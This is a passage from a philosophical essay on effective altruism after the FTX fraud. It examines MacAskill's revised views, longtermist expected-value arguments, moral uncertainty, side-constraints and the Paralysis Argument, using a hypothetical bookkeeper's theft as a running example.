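MacAskill does not completely clear the movement's ideas of blame. He still worries about moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to do something bad, though he is unsure how well the psychological research on it has held up. He also suspects that Bankman-Fried habitually paid too little attention to what could go wrong. The evidence seems to support a position between his and his critics'. Nobody has produced a calculation showing that the fraud would do the most good, but Ellison, who helped commit it, testified that a view about maximising utility had gradually made her more willing to lie and steal.

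If Soltes is right, this is awkward for MacAskill's rule too, because most of his case against doing harm for the greater good is a warning to people not to trust their calculations. That warning will not stop someone who drifts into fraud without calculating anything.

### What MacAskill changed in 2024

MacAskill now wants to present EA "in the context of the whole of morality". He used to emphasise what was distinctive about it, such as its demand for much more benevolence than commonsense morality requires. He says he will give more prominence to commonsense prohibitions because of human error and moral uncertainty, the two reasons he had already given Carroll.

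The change is mostly in presentation. In a footnote, he quotes his view on maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means judging an act by how strongly each moral theory favours it, weighted by one's credence in that theory. He believes this leads to something like consequentialism with side-constraints, with a heavy emphasis on consequences for the long-run future. He held that view before FTX collapsed, and it still includes the emphasis on the long run.

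His view of people in the movement changed more. In an interview before the collapse, he discussed what he called the "corruption worry", the fear that people who take lucrative jobs in order to donate will lose their ideals. He said this did not seem to be happening among committed effective altruists, partly because their community praised them for giving, and he named Bankman-Fried as the biggest success story. In 2024 he rejected this attitude as "EA exceptionalism". He now assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that effective altruists are about average in every respect unrelated to EA, including their likelihood of committing crimes, and he does not treat veganism or generous giving as proof of honesty.

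MacAskill also thinks that effective altruists should be visibly stricter about ordinary rules than other people, because outsiders now have more reason to distrust them. He suggests that if everyone drives at 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone, an effective altruist should now drive at 30. A commenter objected that, in the same analogy, Bankman-Fried had been driving at 60, and the people who noticed had failed to stop him. On this view, effective altruists should learn to confront reckless colleagues, and those who were already careful can carry on as before.

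MacAskill's own answer to that problem is governance. He thinks that knowing FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer would have helped far more than better judgements of Bankman-Fried's character. Such judgements had gone wrong before. In 2018 a group of staff left Alameda, some describing Bankman-Fried as reckless and unwilling to accept a lower return. When his companies flourished, several decided that they had misjudged him or that he had matured. MacAskill had heard their complaints and drew the same conclusion.

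Greenberg was not fully persuaded. He suggested that the effects of character and incentives multiply each other, and that people with certain traits might be five or ten times as likely to commit a major fraud. MacAskill thought that was probably true but doubted that anyone could measure the traits reliably, whereas it is easy to find out whether a company has a board. One commenter wanted to know whether anyone at the foundation had asked in 2021 if FTX had one.

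He applies the same lesson to companies developing artificial intelligence. He thinks oversight, honest feedback and incentives to build safe systems matter more than having the "good guys" in charge, which some people who worry about the technology consider most important. He agrees that having them in charge matters too. He adds that recent events show how hard it is to make governance "genuinely a check on power". Five months earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who got his job back within a week.

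## Whether the rule holds when the whole future is at stake

The bookkeeper's theft looks far more attractive if the $5,000 goes towards preventing a catastrophe that would end humanity. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting such a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. At that rate, $5,000 has a one in 20 billion chance. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more, on assumptions they consider cautious. Multiplying the two figures gives an average of 5,000 lives saved, compared with one from the health programme, for the same loss to the client.

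The philosopher Seth Lazar argued on the podcast Hi-Phi Nation that longtermists who accept sums like this cannot also insist on strict honesty. He called it "intellectually inconsistent" to believe both that the stakes are astronomical and that acting with integrity is still very important. He thought that if 10^48 future people matter, and their existence depends on what people do now, this must make an enormous difference to what anyone may do.

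Kieran Setiya approached the question through the trolley problem in an article for the Guardian. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They also think he may not push someone in front of it to save the five, and that a doctor may not murder one patient to save five others. Setiya wrote that if philosophers can't find a meaningful difference between these cases, they should conclude that pushing and murdering are permissible too. That would allow a moral defence of Bankman-Fried, who may have miscalculated but would have had "a respectable philosophical argument on his side". Setiya rejected this defence and drew on Judith Jarvis Thomson's work to argue against causing harm for the greater good.

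### Why higher stakes do not rescue a bad bet

Richard Yetter Chappell, who wrote the textbook chapter on rights with MacAskill and Meissner, thinks Lazar and Setiya both treat the FTX fraud as if it were a thought experiment. In a thought experiment, philosophers stipulate what each option will achieve and teach their students to accept it, but a real fraud has no guaranteed outcome. Chappell believes integrity is valuable at least partly because longtermist projects depend on other people's support and cooperation, so a person can consistently care about both integrity and the far future.

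The size of the stakes doesn't settle whether the rule holds, because higher stakes can also mean a larger expected loss. For example, an act with a 40 percent chance of gaining S and a 60 percent chance of losing S has an expected value of 0.4S − 0.6S = −0.2S. It loses 20 on average if S is 100, and 200,000 if S is 1,000,000. Chappell thinks that stealing to give is more seriously wrong when the money is for the long-term future, because there is more to ruin.

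This works only if the possible loss grows with the possible gain. If failure always costs 1,000, the act has an expected value of −560 when the gain is 100 and +399,400 when the gain is 1,000,000. Much therefore depends on whether a failed fraud damages the future or only the people involved. Chappell argues that it damages the future. Bankman-Fried's fraud harmed the reputation of the causes he supported and put off other donors and researchers. Those causes had been doing well before his money arrived, and Chappell thinks they would have been fine if Alameda had gone bankrupt without fraud.

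The same reasoning applies to the bookkeeper. Suppose she has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, and the scandal would cost the project $100,000 in donations. She gains the project $5,000 but loses it $10,000 in expectation. The expected loss exceeds the gain whether each dollar saves one future life or a million, because the same number multiplies both.

Chappell also denies that Bankman-Fried had a respectable argument. A religious inquisitor might be justified if his beliefs about the world were true, at least on any view that allows exceptions to moral rules, but that doesn't give him a moral defence, because his beliefs are unreasonable. Chappell thinks the same is true of someone who conveniently persuades himself that fraud will help humanity.

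This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it concedes something to Lazar. Chappell doesn't think longtermists should keep to commonsense morality if doing so really threatens their goals, and he can't see why anyone who expected a fraud to make the world better would still oppose it. MacAskill's rule seems stricter, since his endorsement of side-constraints in August 2022 didn't depend on whether causing harm would have bad consequences.

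### Acts that nobody will discover

The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* raises an objection to the argument that breaking moral rules for the greater good usually backfires. If a violation is wrong because of how others will react to it, someone who expects to keep it secret can easily convince himself that it isn't so bad. The article suggests that the argument may therefore be dangerous to state publicly, even if it is sound.

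If the bookkeeper's chance of discovery is one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the expected loss to the project falls from $10,000 to $100. The theft now has a net expected benefit of $4,900.

A defender of the rule can reply that people who want to do something are bad at estimating whether they will get away with it. The judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried thought he had misjudged his chances of being caught. Even if the theft stays secret, the project may waste the money or make the danger worse. These replies apply to most real thefts, but not to one that would stay secret and would help, and the client has lost her money whether or not she ever finds out.

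### Why moral uncertainty gives less protection as the stakes rise

Moral uncertainty fills this gap, because on a theory of rights, a secret theft is as wrong as a public one. But it has its own problem with large numbers. Suppose, again only for illustration, that someone splits her credence equally between a theory on which an act gains G and a theory on which it costs 1,000. The act's expected choiceworthiness is (0.5 × G) − (0.5 × 1,000). This is −450 if G is 100, so she should refuse, but +499,500 if G is 1,000,000, so she should go ahead.

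Greater confidence in rights makes little difference. Someone who gives 99.8 percent credence to the theory that condemns the act, and 0.2 percent to the other, still calculates the act's expected value as (0.002 × 1,000,000) − (0.998 × 1,000) = +1,002.

Chappell is suspicious of MacAskill's appeal to moral uncertainty for a related reason. He points out that almost nobody except Kant thinks you should refuse to lie if the entire future of humanity depends on it. He concludes that every reasonable moral theory agrees with utilitarianism when the stakes are high enough. If he is right, it is a mistake to count 1,000 against the act in the sum, because the act would be acceptable even under a moderate theory of rights at G = 1,000,000. The person would then have no disagreement between theories to hedge against.

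If one theory includes an absolute constraint that makes the act infinitely wrong, no finite G can make up for it, and the total is negative infinity. The same thing happens even if she gives the theory a credence of one in a billion, so a view she considers almost certainly false would decide what she does. Absolute theories can also conflict. If one absolutely forbids lying and another absolutely forbids letting an innocent person die when a lie would save him, lying and telling the truth both come out infinitely bad, and the method gives no answer.

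In their book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest a partial remedy. Where theories share no common scale, they propose giving each an equal say by adjusting for how widely the values it assigns vary. This stops a theory from dominating merely because it uses bigger numbers. But consequentialism's influence would still be greatest in the decisions to which it assigns the highest stakes, which are the ones that worry Lazar.

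In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill summarises his own view as something like consequentialism with side-constraints. He reaches this view by maximising expected choiceworthiness, so the side-constraints hold only as long as the weighing favours them, and a large enough G can remove them.

### Side-constraints in the case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill avoid this problem by leaving serious side-constraints out of their argument. They defend strong longtermism, which holds that nothing about people's present actions matters more than their effects on the far future. They first argue that far-future effects largely determine how good people's most important options are. Unless consequentialism is true, it doesn't follow that people ought to choose the options with the best effects, so they need a further argument for that claim.

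The first premise of that further argument is that a person ought to choose a near-best option if the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraints apply and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. The second is that today's most important decisions meet those conditions. Greaves and MacAskill mean decisions about where to donate and which career to pursue. These don't normally require wronging anybody, so the conclusion doesn't imply that the bookkeeper has a duty to steal. Chappell's *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* calls the first premise "extremely modest" and notes that even someone who thinks certain acts are always wrong can accept it.

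In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill consider whether strong longtermism could justify atrocities, such as whether the guillotine would be justified if the French Revolution helped to make the world more liberal and democratic. They give two reasons for thinking it would not. Absolute or nearly absolute prohibitions are much more plausible for such serious wrongs, and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good, as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

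The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* was less careful. Its principle was that very high stakes tend to outweigh both constraints and people's freedom to pursue their own interests, so one ought simply to do whatever is best. On that principle, the bookkeeper would probably have to steal. Greaves and colleagues also omit the exception in their popular account. They say that people must perform the act with the best effects when those effects are much better than the alternatives and any difference in personal sacrifice is small. Their examples are harmless, such as wading into a pond to save a drowning child, but the principle as written would also require a murder that met the same conditions.

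The final version of the paper came out in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection that Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. This version keeps the 2021 definition of strong longtermism, which Floris quotes. Floris argues that anyone who gives distant future people less stringent rights than the living must reject strong longtermism, but can accept a moderate version.

Mogensen used a well-known example to argue, against the 2019 principle, that high stakes don't always decide what a person ought to do. Jones is stuck under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. A large enough audience would get more total enjoyment from the match than Jones would get relief from the rescue, but many people think that someone should rescue him however many viewers are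 watching.

This could help the bookkeeper's client. The theft would give each future person only a minute chance of a benefit, and if such chances count as trivial, they might never add up to a justification for robbing her. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that no Briton was obliged to fight in the Second World War, since each made only a tiny difference to each person he might protect. They concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

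Chappell describes a more radical defence by the philosopher David Wiggins. Wiggins holds that the good results of an atrocity don't count in its favour at all, so its wrongness doesn't have to outweigh G, however large G is. The drawback is that one may not commit an atrocity even to save everybody else.

These defences are all stronger for murder than for theft. A nearly absolute ban is easy to believe in for massacres but not for taking $5,000, and people trying to raise money for the future are much more likely to be tempted by fraud than by killing. For them, having honest alternatives is a better safeguard. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, another chapter of the utilitarianism textbook, likewise finds that adding constraints to a consequentialist view makes little practical difference. But Greaves and MacAskill claim only that an honest alternative exists in almost all cases.

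### The Paralysis Argument

In *The Paralysis Argument* (2019), MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a broader ban on causing harm, which might seem to deal with the remaining cases, would also forbid nearly everything else. They challenge the ordinary belief that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and that only a larger benefit can make up for a harm.

They begin with a drive to the supermarket. It delays other drivers slightly, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. As a result, someone is born who would not otherwise have existed. That person will affect many other people, and some of his descendants will cause fatal car accidents that would not have happened without the drive. The drive will also prevent other accidents. Over the centuries, it may cause and prevent thousands of deaths.

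The driver has no reason to expect more deaths than rescues, so a consequentialist can ignore both, but people who think harms weigh more than benefits can't. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the driver to someone who owns a pair of enchanted dice. If she rolls them, she will get a dollar and either save a life or kill someone, with no way to tell which is more likely. Most non-consequentialists would tell her not to roll.

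Suppose that the drive will cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others, and that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing or allowing one. The drive scores −200 + 100 = −100. If the driver stays at home, she allows 100 deaths and 100 survivals, which cancel out. The groceries are worth far less than 100, so she should stay at home. MacAskill and Mogensen deny that saving people personally deserves extra credit, which could have restored the balance. If you could use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five, you should let them use it.

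The same problem applies to obviously good acts. A woman who rescues a child becomes partly responsible for everything the child and its descendants go on to do, and these unpredictable effects outweigh the rescue. It seems to follow that everyone should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this as absurd and conclude that, unless another objection works, something in the ordinary view of harm has to change.

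MacAskill and Mogensen consider several objections. One is that harm doesn't count if it comes about through other people's free choices. They reply that an arms dealer should refuse to supply a murderous dictator, even if a competitor will make the sale instead. That reply fits badly with MacAskill's 2013 argument for donating from a career in the arms industry. Another objection is that people may ignore effects they can't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no single cut-off in probability can separate foreseeable from unforeseeable effects, because a risk small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be intolerable when a million are.

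A better objection is that the drive is fair to everybody, since it is as likely to help any given person as to harm them. MacAskill and Mogensen respond by imagining a town that buys a computer-controlled ambulance, which will run over a pedestrian if that is the only way to get a larger number of patients to hospital. Every resident is safer on balance, but they think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. This reply doesn't seem decisive, because the town knows in advance how its ambulance will kill and whom the death will benefit, while the driver knows neither about her trip to the shops.

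MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred answer is to act for the sake of the long-term future. Someone who works to prevent human extinction has a reason on the same scale as the unpredictable harms, so she may act. But her whole life would have to serve that goal, and a trip to buy milk would be permissible only if it helped. They accept that this is extremely demanding. They add that consequentialism is just as demanding, so its opponents could no longer object to it on that ground. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to revise the usual distinctions between doing and allowing and between harming and benefiting.

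MacAskill's rule is therefore easier to defend as a ban on using people or violating their rights. Such a ban applies to the bookkeeper, who uses her client's money without permission, but not to the driver, who uses nobody. But on his answer to the Paralysis Argument, the expected good of the far future can outweigh an enormous number of unintended deaths. He then has to explain why it can't also outweigh one theft. Since the theft doesn't do more damage than those deaths, the explanation must be that using someone is a different kind of wrong.

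A rule this narrow doesn't cover harm that is only a side effect, such as pollution from a factory whose owner donates the profits. In 2013 MacAskill allowed such harm when the benefit was much larger, and a benefit of trillions of lives will always be much larger than the harm.
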